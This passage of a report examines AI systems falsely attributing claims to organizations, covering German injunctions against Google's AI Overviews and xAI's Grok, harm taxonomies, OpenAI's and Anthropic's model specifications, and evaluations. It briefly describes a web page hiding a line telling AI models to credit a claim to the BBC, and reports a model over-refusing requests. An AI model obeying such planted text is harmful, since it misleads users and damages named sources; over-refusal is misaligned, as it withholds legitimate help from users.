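The other was a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that neither Overview contained this claim and that readers could at most have inferred it. This is puzzling because the Overview of 20 January, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning of a "well-known scam" involving exactly those practices. The judges may have read this warning as describing the scam and not the publishers, but they give no explanation.

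Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs, and Google had to pay the remaining 80%. If Google breaks the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, or detention for its managers. The court refused to limit the order to Germany.

### The law firm cited for the accusation

Both Overviews cited a law firm's article whose title began "Beware of". The official German text removes the firm's name, but an unofficial English translation, Munich Regional Court I (2026), names it as Loschelder Leisenberg. The article was the first source listed, and the claim about phone calls and "Premium Gold packages" clearly came from it, but it did not mention either publisher.

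A reader could therefore have believed that lawyers had publicly warned customers about Verlagshaus24. Such a warning is more persuasive than an anonymous review because a law firm is supposed to check its facts before accusing a company of fraud. If the publishers' staff had seen only the Overview, they might have threatened to sue the firm. The judgment contains no record of any such threat or of the firm losing clients, and the firm was not a party to the case.

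The false attribution helped the publishers win. The court reasoned that an ordinary list of search results would hardly have included the article, or at least not put it first, because it had nothing to do with the publishers. The article's presence in the Overview therefore supported the finding that Google had made a statement of its own. The ruling also gives the law firm some protection, because it confirms that the owner of a cited page is not responsible for accusations that appear only in the Overview.

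But the order does not protect the firm's own reputation. It prohibits certain claims about the two publishers, so Google could cite the same article for an accusation against a third company without violating it. The firm would have to bring its own case, and German law offers it a better starting point than American defamation law does. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview that a magazine had invented. In 1980 it ruled for the novelist Heinrich Böll after a commentator attributed words to him that he had not said. Under these decisions, a false attribution can violate the personality right of the person named as the speaker.

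Both of those plaintiffs were individuals, and a company's personality right is narrower. Another difficulty for the law firm would be that the Overviews only linked to its article, without a phrase such as "according to Loschelder Leisenberg". The Munich court refused the publishers' request about dubious sales, explaining that it can prohibit an implied claim only if the claim is factual and readers can't avoid drawing it from the text. Google could argue that a link merely offers further reading.

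The law firm could answer with the argument Google made in court, that reasonable users recognize from the links that an Overview is based on the linked pages. If that is right, those users would also conclude that the firm's article contained the accusation.

### Google's reply and its appeal

*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying on 12 June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the company planned to appeal. Google added that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate, though some miss context or misinterpret web pages. AI Overviews may be accurate overall, but that would not help the publishers affected by two inaccurate ones.

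The decision is an interim injunction, although the translation misleadingly calls it a "Final Judgment". *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) confirms that it was open to appeal in June. No appeal court appears to have ruled on it since.

### Campact and Grok

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns and is funded by private donations. On 6 August 2025, the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on X with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. According to the list, Campact got a high share of its money from the federal government. The list cited ARD's Tagesschau and parliamentary reports as its sources.

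The Hamburg court prohibited the claim about Campact on 23 September (LG Hamburg, 2025). Campact denied receiving public money directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true. The company had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on this point, so the court treated the claim as false.

It made no difference that an AI had written the post. The court expected users of X to take Grok's statements as factual, especially because Grok described them as based on facts. It held that xAI had adopted the claim as its own by presenting it on an account the company ran.

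Tagesschau's position was much like the BBC's in the clinic example. In its order, the court did not discuss the sources Grok named or examine what Tagesschau had reported. It therefore did not establish that the attribution was also false, though this is likely if Campact receives no public money. Without a link, readers could not easily check the attribution. Campact's opponents might have cited Tagesschau when repeating the claim, and its supporters might have accused Tagesschau of spreading it.

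Like the Munich injunction, this decision was temporary. heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI could still challenge it and that the main proceedings were pending.

### How the two rulings differ

Both courts considered how the answer appeared to readers and held the company responsible for it. The Munich judgment is the more useful precedent because Google contested almost every point, so the judges had to address its defences based on search engines, the DSA and users' ability to check. The Hamburg court had much less to decide because xAI did not respond. Grok also posted under its own name from xAI's account, which looks more like a public statement by the company than a search result does.

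The rulings also show that what damages an organization depends on what it does. Many charities openly accept public money, but suggesting that Campact depends on the state could undermine its claim to be independent. The Munich court, by contrast, saw little harm in an alleged link between a publisher and a debt collector. A similar argument about context might help an impartial public broadcaster if an AI system falsely attributed a political opinion to it.

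Campact learned of the false claim because the exchange was publicly visible on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Tagesschau could also have found the post and replied to it. By contrast, the law firm in the Munich case would have learned of the Overview only if someone on its staff had searched for a shop the firm had never written about, or if a reader had told it.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno regards the two cases as part of a wider agreement among German courts. A Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that such liability was possible in principle under competition law. In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno goes too far in concluding that any company "now owns" what its AI system tells the public, because the Munich and Hamburg decisions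 are interim rulings by regional courts. An appeal from the Hamm ruling could produce a more authoritative answer.

### Whether liability will make AI systems avoid small organizations

In Search Engine Journal's *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, web consultant Slobodan Manic objects that a company liable for its AI's statements about a business will become careful rather than accurate. Its AI may hedge, or leave out any business it can't verify. Organizations with names that resemble others or details that vary between websites are the most likely to be left out. Many small businesses and charities fit this description, and a charity missing from AI answers could lose donors even though nobody has said anything false about it.

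Manic concedes that no platform has announced such a change. Google argued more broadly at the Munich hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search at all, but the judges noted that the company neither explained nor substantiated this.

In the little evidence available, however, the AI systems became more accurate about the organizations without avoiding them. After the publishers complained, Google's Overviews continued to name Verlagshaus24 and distinguished it from the business they had confused it with. When heise tested Grok after the Hamburg order, it correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. But Campact and the publishers had lawyers, and the companies knew exactly which claims to correct. AI systems might stop mentioning a bakery that has never complained, and these two examples can't show whether that is happening.

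The courts' requirements also give AI companies little reason to avoid names altogether. Nobody can sue over an Overview that gives a bakery's correct address. The Munich court expected Google to compare an accusation with the pages it was based on, which would have been enough to reject the claims about the other two businesses. Neither court awarded damages, which in Germany generally require fault. A company that corrects its system after a complaint therefore faces limited risk, unless a higher court decides that it must check every Overview in advance.

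Manic's objection is stronger for accusations that are true but hard to prove. The Munich court rejected customer reviews as evidence, so Google may stop summarizing complaints about businesses even when many customers have had the same experience. Dishonest businesses would benefit, and their customers would lose a warning. But Google could still list the reviews and articles as ordinary search results, so a customer of a real subscription trap could still find a lawyer's warning about it by opening the page.

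Google could also try to reduce its liability by attributing accusations more often. For example, an Overview might read "Customers on a review site complain that the shop ignores letters" instead of stating as fact that it does. The judgment does not settle whether this would be enough, but attribution would make the claim easier to defend and tell readers more about where it came from. It would also put more sources' names next to accusations, and attributing an accusation to the wrong source would harm that source.

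Researchers could test the objection by repeating the same searches about small organizations over several months in several countries, recording how often each organization appears and whether the answer is correct. If the organizations appeared less often in German results after May 2026 but not in results elsewhere, that would support Manic, though Google might apply the same changes everywhere.

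In the meantime, Manic advises businesses to check AI-generated statements about them regularly and to publish clear, consistent information about themselves. This is reasonable advice for Verlagshaus24, which can search for its own name. It would help the law firm little, because an AI system can cite the firm's article as the source for an accusation against any company, and the firm can't search for every company.

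## Where harm taxonomies place the organization named as a source

A harm taxonomy lists the kinds of damage AI can do. Researchers and regulators use these taxonomies to classify incidents, and developers use them to choose tests. If a taxonomy has no category for harm to organizations falsely named as sources, people who rely on it can easily miss that harm, even if it happens often.

There is no agreed standard list of AI harms. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) notes that "harm" is rarely defined precisely. Some definitions leave little room for organizations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes incidents as events that harmed or could have harmed "individuals, property, or the environment". The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, discusses a similar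 definition that adds health and individuals' fundamental rights, and expects the European standards supporting the EU's AI Act to adopt it. Under either definition, damage to the reputation of an organization such as the BBC would count only if reputation counts as property.

### Who counts as a victim

Early taxonomies focused on people who believe a false answer. Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* describes a 2021 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which has six groups of risks with three or four harms in each. Its misinformation group covers harm to people who take a false answer as fact, and a wider loss of trust in shared information. It does not mention harm to an organization named as the source of the answer.

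The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement on generative AI to its general framework for managing AI risks. The supplement lists 12 risks. The one that comes closest to covering harm to a falsely named source is "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, which means confidently stated false content "by which users may be misled or deceived". NIST mentions invented citations only because they may persuade people to trust a wrong answer.

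Two other NIST headings come close to covering harm to a falsely named organization. Information integrity concerns content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, but the main victim is the public, which loses trust in valid evidence. Intellectual property includes the unauthorized production of "trademarked" content, which could cover an invented article under The Guardian's name. But NIST's fuller discussion of that risk deals with copyright and people's likenesses, not trademarks.

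The general framework, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, recognizes that AI can harm organizations and people who don't use it. Its examples include harm to an organization's reputation, according to a summary by the testing company Nemko Digital. That organization could be one named as a source, but it is more naturally read as the company using the AI, because the framework advises organizations on managing their own risks. *Risks and harms*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, uses "reputational" in this narrower sense, for the trust a company loses when it treats consumers, employees or citizens badly. A company could therefore list reputational damage among its AI risks and consider only its own reputation.

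The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader, combining 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The nearest subdomain, "False or misleading information", covers inaccurate beliefs in users and the harm people suffer when they make decisions based on those beliefs. Read literally, this excludes both the clinic and the BBC, because the patients made the decisions.

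Some of MIT's other subdomains cover related but different problems. "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" is about unequal treatment of groups, often by race or gender. The fraud subdomain includes impersonating a "trusted or fake individual" for money, but when ChatGPT invents a Guardian article, it imitates an organization, and nobody intends to defraud anyone.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body, does let people report harm to an organization's reputation. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, seven of them compulsory. One compulsory item is the type of harm, and the choices include "reputational". An optional item covers who was affected, with choices such as business, government and civil society, so a report can record reputational harm without identifying the victim. "Business" also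 wouldn't distinguish Wolf River, which Google's AI Overview falsely accused, from the *Star Tribune*, which it cited for the accusation.

The OECD's definition of an incident is narrower than its form and does not mention reputation. It covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities and the environment, as well as violations of human rights and of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An invented Guardian article would probably qualify if it infringed a trademark, as the publishers suing Cohere allege such articles do, but a single false sentence credited to a charity might not.

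The closest-fitting taxonomy comes from AIAAIC, a project that has documented more than 1,500 AI incidents and issues. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as damage to "third-parties" and lists nine types and 69 specific harms. The reputational type explicitly includes organizations. One harm of this type, loss of confidence or trust, is a misleading or unfair change in how people view an organization that makes it harder for the organization to, for example, raise capital or recruit staff. This is close to what the BBC feared from Apple's alerts, although few named sources could prove the practical consequences.

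Abercrombie and colleagues compared their taxonomy with eight others and found a heading for reputational harm in only three of the eight: those of the OECD, the privacy group EPIC and researchers at Sony.

### One invented article under four taxonomies

In 2023, a researcher asked the Guardian for an article that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to one of the newspaper's reporters. The case is a good test of harm taxonomies because much of the harm fell on the newspaper.

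| Taxonomy | Closest heading | Victim under that heading | Place for The Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Confabulation | The researcher, as a user | Possibly under intellectual property |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | False or misleading information | The researcher, as a user | None |
| Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Reputational harm | Whoever the person filing the report selects | "Business", if that person answers the optional item |
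| Abercrombie and colleagues (AIAAIC) | Loss of confidence or trust | The Guardian | Yes |

AIAAIC's coders can assign several harms to one incident. Here they could add misuse of The Guardian's trademark, financial loss from the time staff spent searching, and information degradation, which covers the spread of false content. They could also record a loss of personality rights for the reporter, who had no control over how ChatGPT used their name.

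They would then mark each harm as actual if public sources explicitly report it, or potential if those sources suggest it is reasonably likely. The Guardian's staff did search, so the staff time it took could count as an actual harm. The loss of trust would be only potential, because The Guardian warned that readers might become suspicious but did not report that any had. Most reputational harm to named sources would look merely potential under this rule, because hardly anyone has measured it.

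### What incident databases record

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has an entry on the suit that Nikkei and *The Asahi Shimbun* brought against Perplexity. The newspapers complain of false attribution as well as copying, but the entry's title mentions only "Unauthorized Article Use". A count of false attributions based on titles would miss this case.

The monitor finds its incidents in news reports, so it favours newspapers and broadcasters, which can publicize their own complaints, as the BBC did with Apple. A library that spends a morning looking for an invented book is much less likely to appear. Perset and colleagues describe plans to accept reports directly, on a form where people can identify themselves as an "affected stakeholder". The library could then report the problem, if it thought the effort worthwhile.

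The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, shows codes from several taxonomies side by side. Its MIT codes record the risk domain, the entity that caused the harm, the timing and the intent. An invented Guardian article would be coded as false information that an AI caused unintentionally after the AI's release. Those codes alone can't separate incidents that harmed a newspaper from incidents that harmed its readers.

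The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents from the same database on 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings agree with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The totals still need care because an incident can count under several types of harm, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and the database depends on voluntary reports.

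The tracker also leaves out harm that builds up over many events, which is a serious gap for named sources. Thousands of claims falsely credited to the BBC could do it a lot of damage even though each one may do almost none, and each would probably count as negligible in the tracker. What should count as one incident is also unclear, since a database could reasonably record the invented references that Zhao and colleagues studied as one incident or as many.

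Totals differ even for the broadest codes. The AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other, so about 42% are intentional. An older summary of the same database by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put that share at 51%. The two may cover different periods, but researchers who search unintentional incidents for false attributions would need to know why the figures differ. Fraud was also subdomain 4.3 in the older summary and is 4.2 now, so a count by code number could combine different harms.

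### Whether the named source needs its own category

A separate category would change what investigators check. Someone who treats the clinic example as possible misinformation will look for a court record of the fine and may stop if they find one. To find the harm to the BBC, the investigator has to search the BBC's archive.

The remedy is also different, because the BBC needs the assistant to stop crediting it with the story. A developer that tests only for misinformation might make its model's claims more accurate without measuring how often the model credits them to the wrong organization.

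The category might also be less contentious than misinformation, because people can determine whether The Guardian published a particular article without agreeing on what counts as misinformation. NIST is revising its general framework, and the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the 2024 guidance on generative AI, but a later revision could weaken that guidance's information integrity heading.

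However, AIAAIC already has a heading that fits, so coders may only need to apply it and name the organization. A new heading could also add to the confusion that MIT's repository is meant to reduce. Slattery notes that existing frameworks sometimes use the same word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. One coder might classify an invented Guardian article as false attribution, another as loss of trust and a third as trademark misuse.

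Coding incidents consistently is already difficult. AIAAIC's working group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, over nine rounds, while it looked for definitions that coders interpreted differently. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harms, such as financial loss, from intangible ones. CSET considers data on tangible harm more consistent and less noisy. Damage to a newspaper's reputation is mostly intangible, at least until the newspaper loses readers or income.

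A rare category can also score badly on the usual measures of agreement. AIAAIC's group used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people code 100 incidents and disagree about two of them. If each puts 50 incidents in the category, alpha is 0.96. If each puts only two incidents in it, alpha falls to 0.49, because two people who rarely use a category would seldom disagree about it even if they coded at random. A new category for false attribution would probably have few entries at first, so it could look unreliable even with a clear definition.

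A simpler option is to keep the existing types of harm and add a field for the victim's role. An incident form could list each victim as the user, the described party, the named source or someone else. Coders could then record reputational harm to both Wolf River and the *Star Tribune* and still tell the two apart. New counts by type of harm would also remain comparable with older ones. The OECD's form already has an "other (specify)" option for affected stakeholders, where a newspaper could write that an AI system had falsely named it as a source, but a fixed choice would be easier to count.

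This field would do little for developers who use a taxonomy to choose tests before any incident occurs. To help them, NIST could widen its definition of confabulation, without adding a new category, to include false content that harms the people and organizations it describes or cites. Developers would then have a reason to check a claim's attribution even when the claim is true.

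## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's model specifications say about harm to a named source

A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its models should behave, and it could help prevent false attributions. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Both companies want their models to be honest and to consider people outside the conversation, but neither document appears to have a rule for organizations that a model falsely names as sources.

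This gap could affect testing as well as training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and as an attempt to list all the high-level policies that matter for measurement. If the list leaves out false attribution, a model could do well on tests based on the Spec, such as those Guo and Wolfe (2026) released in March, and still falsely attribute stories to the BBC.

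### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: a model should stay true to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

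Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, minimizing harm and care, could protect a named source. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following professional norms. An invented story affects the newspaper credited with it, and both journalists and scholars have strong norms against making up sources. But applying these values to named sources is an inference from general language.

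In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the new text with the old one and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the same basic order of authority. The detailed rules in the 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) are therefore still a useful guide, although OpenAI has since changed some of them.

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override a system-level one. Businesses that build products on the models can override developer-level rules, and users can override user-level rules with an explicit instruction. The context of a request can be enough to override the weakest rules, called guidelines.

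"Do not lie" was a user-level rule in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. It barred the model from misleading "the user, developer, or third parties", either by making intentionally untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The mention of third parties gives a named source limited protection, because the rule covers those who are misled. When ChatGPT invents a BBC report, the BBC is harmed because readers believe the report, but the BBC isn't misled, since it knows what it published.

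The passage closest to defamation was in a list of risks, which included the example of "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that social media might then amplify. This would cover the false claims about Mark Walters, but not the false claims about Wolf River Electric, a company, or the harm to the newspaper that Google cited as their source. Mowshowitz reports that the new version replaces the category containing this example with a broader one for failures that originate with the model.

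The 2025 rules on impersonation were narrow. A model that speaks had to use a preset voice, which would stop it from imitating a real newsreader. In one example, a user wanted to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the correct response was to refuse and offer legitimate help with the claim. Neither covers a written statement in an organization's name. A root-level rule on intellectual property could in principle cover trademarks, but its examples concern copying, such as reproducing song lyrics. Models also had to operate within applicable law, but that requirement protects a named source only as far as the law does, which courts in the United States and Germany are still deciding.

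Two of OpenAI's examples show careful attribution. When a user asks about American school test scores, the model searches the web, then writes "According to CollegeBoard's annual report" and adds a citation. In the other example, the model searches before quoting OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec. OpenAI included these examples to illustrate rules about fairness and controversial topics, so a developer could easily overlook what they imply about citing sources.

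### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "rules of action" with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the October changes widened the difference.

The version of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 sets a higher standard of honesty for Claude than many people set for themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies or express more confidence than it has. These norms apply to "sincere assertions", meaning statements that Claude itself puts forward as true. If a user asks for a persuasive essay or a role-play, Claude isn't lying when it writes things it doesn't believe.

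Whether Claude should write such a text then depends on its likely harms and benefits. Anthropic wants Claude to consider how probable and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. That standard clearly applies to an invented citation in an ordinary answer, because the user wanted a real one. The constitution also says that a conscientious professional doesn't harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. This is the provision that comes closest to protecting a charity from a user who wants to attribute to it statements it never made.

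Anthropic reserves its absolute prohibitions for extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. They don't cover false attribution, so the protection of a falsely named organization depends on Claude's judgment.

### The developer's own reputation

Both companies mention their own reputations. One of the three goals in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". Another was to prevent serious harm to "users or others", which would cover a newspaper's loss of reputation only if that loss counted as serious. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI shortened the first goal to maintaining its "license to operate" and explained that the goals are not direct instructions to the model, though they can help settle ambiguous cases. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic.

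The models can still criticize their makers. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks for a critique of the company for keeping its models closed, and the correct response is to write it.

A developer's concern for its own reputation can also protect other organizations. OpenAI has a reason to stop ChatGPT from inventing *New York Times* articles, because the *Times* can sue and publicize the errors. It has much less reason to prevent false attributions to a small charity that may never learn of them.

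### Four test requests

The table shows how both documents apply to four requests and where they protect a named source. "Stated" means the document has a rule or example that directly covers the point, and "inferred" means the result follows from more general guidance.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Recall what a report said without access to it | Stated: be open about uncertainty. Inferred: do not invent the contents | Stated: be open about uncertainty. Inferred: do not invent the contents |
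| Write a realistic press release in a real charity's name | Inferred: usually write it, but refuse if the user reveals an illicit purpose | Inferred: usually write it, but refuse if harmful deception seems likely |
| Write an obvious parody of a newspaper | Inferred from a close example: write it | Inferred: write it |
| Summarize a retrieved article that does not support the user's claim | Stated: do not mislead the user. Inferred: point out the mismatch | Stated: do not deceive the user. Inferred: point out the mismatch |

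Suppose a user asks what a Red Cross report said about water supplies in a war zone, and the model can't search. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required the model to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. The model could describe what it remembers and add that it can't check the report. It should not invent a page number or quotation to make the answer look complete.

In OpenAI's closest example, a user asks to see a 2020 news article about COVID. The correct response is to explain that the model can't bypass paywalls and to ask what the user wants to know. OpenAI wrote this example to protect copyright, but the response also protects the newspaper's name by not inventing an article. Cohere's Command allegedly invented a Guardian article when it lacked the real one.

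The press release is the hardest of the four. A user might ask for a release in which a real children's charity announces that it is ending its partnership with a sponsor. Many people have good reasons to ask for this, such as staff in the charity's press office or students practising for a career in public relations. The doctor example doesn't settle the matter because a forged signature, unlike a press release, has few honest uses.

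Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model would probably write the release, because the user explicitly asked for an invented announcement and that overrides the user-level rule on honesty. The model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and it should never ask about a user's purpose to decide whether to refuse. It would have to refuse if the user revealed an illicit plan, such as using the release to manipulate the sponsor's share price. The rules are much less clear about a user who only wanted to embarrass the charity, since that might not be illegal.

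OpenAI leaves much of this problem to its usage policies, which it can enforce by acting against a user's account. According to its 2025 model specification, using a model's output to mislead others may violate those policies. Enforcement can stop the same user from doing it again, but the charity may already be answering calls from donors by then.

Anthropic's harm test would probably give similar results for a press officer and a fraudster. It could give a better result for the user who wants to embarrass the charity, because Claude can consider the damage without first deciding whether the plan is illegal. But Claude has to notice the risk, and a short request may contain no sign of it.

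This request is more dangerous when an AI agent can send email, because the agent could both write the release and send it to newspapers. OpenAI's 2025 rules required models, at root level, to minimize side effects for non-users as well as users. According to Mowshowitz, the October version moves this rule to user level, so an explicit instruction can now override it. He regrets the change but says it may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorize.

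Parody is an easier case. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up "official government statistics", and the correct response is to provide them. OpenAI therefore accepts some false attribution to a named source, here the government, when a user requests it for satire. The same seems to apply to an obvious parody of *The Guardian*. Under Anthropic's approach, a parody isn't a sincere assertion, and it does little harm if readers recognize the joke.

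A joke can lose its context, however. Someone might post a screenshot of one paragraph, or another AI system might retrieve the parody and cite it as news. A model can easily reduce the risk by inventing the reporter's name and keeping the humour obvious in every paragraph.

For the last request, suppose a user writes, "Summarize this BBC article showing that a court fined clinic X", but the article reports that the court dismissed the case. Both companies' honesty rules require the model to point out the error. OpenAI's 2025 text adds that a model should not be sycophantic and may politely push back. Correcting the user also protects the clinic and the BBC.

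The protection is weaker if the user insists, for example by replying, "Write it as if the court fined the clinic, and credit the BBC." An explicit instruction overrides OpenAI's honesty rule, so the model would need another reason to refuse, such as the risk of defaming the clinic. If the statement were true but the BBC had never published it, it wouldn't defame the clinic, and OpenAI's specification might not protect the BBC at all. Claude could still refuse because of the harm to the BBC, but Anthropic's text doesn't show how much that harm should count.

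A false instruction could also come from the web page, whose owner might hide a line telling AI models to credit a claim to the BBC. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text in a web page had no authority by default, and this was a root-level rule.

### Whether honesty rules already cover the harm

The case for relying on honesty rules is strong for ordinary questions. The researcher who asked The Guardian for a missing article wanted a real article, and the people who wrote to the Red Cross about invented records wanted real records. A model that avoided unsupported claims and checked its sources where it could would have avoided these errors without a special rule to protect either organization. Nor would such a rule by itself make models more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026)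 points out.

But "Do not lie" defines a lie as an intentionally untrue statement, and a hallucinated citation usually isn't intentional. The 2025 Spec also requires models to express uncertainty, but this prevents such errors only if the model detects its own uncertainty. A developer who reads "Do not lie" narrowly might test for deliberate deception and treat an invented Guardian article as an ordinary factual mistake.

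Honesty rules also measure an error by how much it misleads the user. If a model credits the BBC with a local newspaper's true story about the clinic, the user still learns the important fact, even if the BBC had decided the evidence was too weak to publish. A rule against withholding information that would "materially change" the user's understanding might not cover the false credit at all.

These rules also don't rank errors by the damage they do to outsiders. Getting the date of a *Rolling Stone* article wrong and crediting the magazine with an invented rape allegation are both factual errors, but the second could do far more harm to the magazine and to the man accused. Anthropic's guidance on severity and OpenAI's language about foreseeable consequences could help their models distinguish the two, but developers would still have to decide to apply that guidance to a magazine's reputation.

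The clearest gap is fabrication that the user requests. OpenAI defends letting explicit instructions override truthfulness by saying that this "keeps the shift transparent and legible". The shift is transparent to the user who gives the instruction, but not to someone who receives a fake press release or to the charity it names, because neither can see the conversation that produced it. The protection the user gives up also belongs partly to the charity, so a novelist can agree to receive false statements but can't agree on the charity's behalf to have them circulated as its own.

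Honesty rules therefore seem adequate for most accidental misattribution if developers train and test for it, but they are inadequate when a user asks for a realistic document in another organization's name.

### What caution would cost

A rule against any statement that might damage an organization's reputation could do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve, because models that followed it would be useless for holding organizations to account. A user who asks what a leaked report revealed about a bank should get an answer that names both the bank and the newspaper that published the report, even if the bank objects, as long as the information is true.

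Satire needs similar protection because it often works by attributing absurd statements to real institutions. A parody newspaper that could refer only to invented governments and companies would lose much of its political point. Requiring a prominent warning on every joke would spoil many of them without protecting anyone from headlines that are already ridiculous.

A model can avoid naming the wrong newspaper by writing "according to reports", but then the newspaper that did the work gets no credit or visits, and the reader loses an easy way to check the claim. Models that search the web should be able to avoid this by confirming the source and naming it.

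Finally, users would lose useful answers. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more than half of the requests in the test by Topaz and colleagues, and in some of those refusals it probably withheld information that would have helped a researcher find the right paper. Often a better answer would describe the study, leave out the details the model doesn't remember, and suggest where to search.

### A proposal for an explicit rule

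The following wording is a proposal. It does not come from either company's document.

1. Credit an organization with a claim, quotation or document only when the source is available to check or there is good reason to be confident about who produced it. Otherwise, say that the attribution is uncertain or leave it out.
2. If a source does not support what the user believes it says, tell the user. Do not present it as support in a text that others are likely to take as fact.
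3. Take more care when a false attribution would be especially damaging, such as an accusation of crime, medical advice or a statement that contradicts the organization's known position.
4. Help with drafts, fiction and parody that use real organizations' names. In a realistic draft, leave placeholders for quotations and contact details that the user has not supplied. Do not help to pass off a fabricated document as authentic.
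5. Do not withhold or soften a true attribution because the organization would dislike it.

The placeholders would change the press release most. A model could write the whole announcement and put "[quotation from the director, to be approved]" where it might otherwise invent a quotation. A real press officer would lose very little, because the director has to approve the quotation anyway. A novelist could ask for an invented director instead. A placeholder would also make it much harder for a careless website editor to publish a false quotation without noticing, and might have prevented some of the quotations wrongly credited to EFF.

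In OpenAI's system, most of this guidance could be a user-level default. The ban on passing off fabricated documents would need to be at the root or system level, because otherwise a user who wanted to deceive people could switch it off. OpenAI might resist, since it tries to keep such rules few, but the ban is narrow and resembles the refusal to help with a doctor's signature. Anthropic could add the same guidance as a worked example of how to weigh harm to third parties.

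Examples would probably matter as much as the wording. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because their answers are obvious and they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which a user announces a plan to commit fraud and asks for a fake press release would have the same weakness. A more useful example would be a request for a charity's press release that quotes its director, with no indication of who is asking.

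The rule would not stop a determined forger, who could fill in the placeholders by hand or use a model whose developer has no such rule. It would help most with false attributions that nobody intended, and with users who would have left an invented quotation in place only because it was already there.

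## Evaluations of false attribution and how they could count its cost to the source

Developers test their models before release and often use the scores to choose between versions. A rule about false attribution would therefore do little if no test measured whether models followed it. Several recent tests come close, but none appears to measure how much a false attribution harms the organization named.

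### What current tests score

Two benchmarks from 2023 show the main approaches. FActScore broke long answers into single facts and counted how many were true, and ALCE checked whether citations supported the text next to them. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) cites FActScore's finding that only 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies were right.

Tests of factual accuracy usually don't score where an answer came from. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each question was based on a BBC story from the same day, and the chatbots could search the web. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. A correct answer earned full marks whichever source the chatbot used or named. Chatbots that cited sources more often were not always more accurate.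 GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third.

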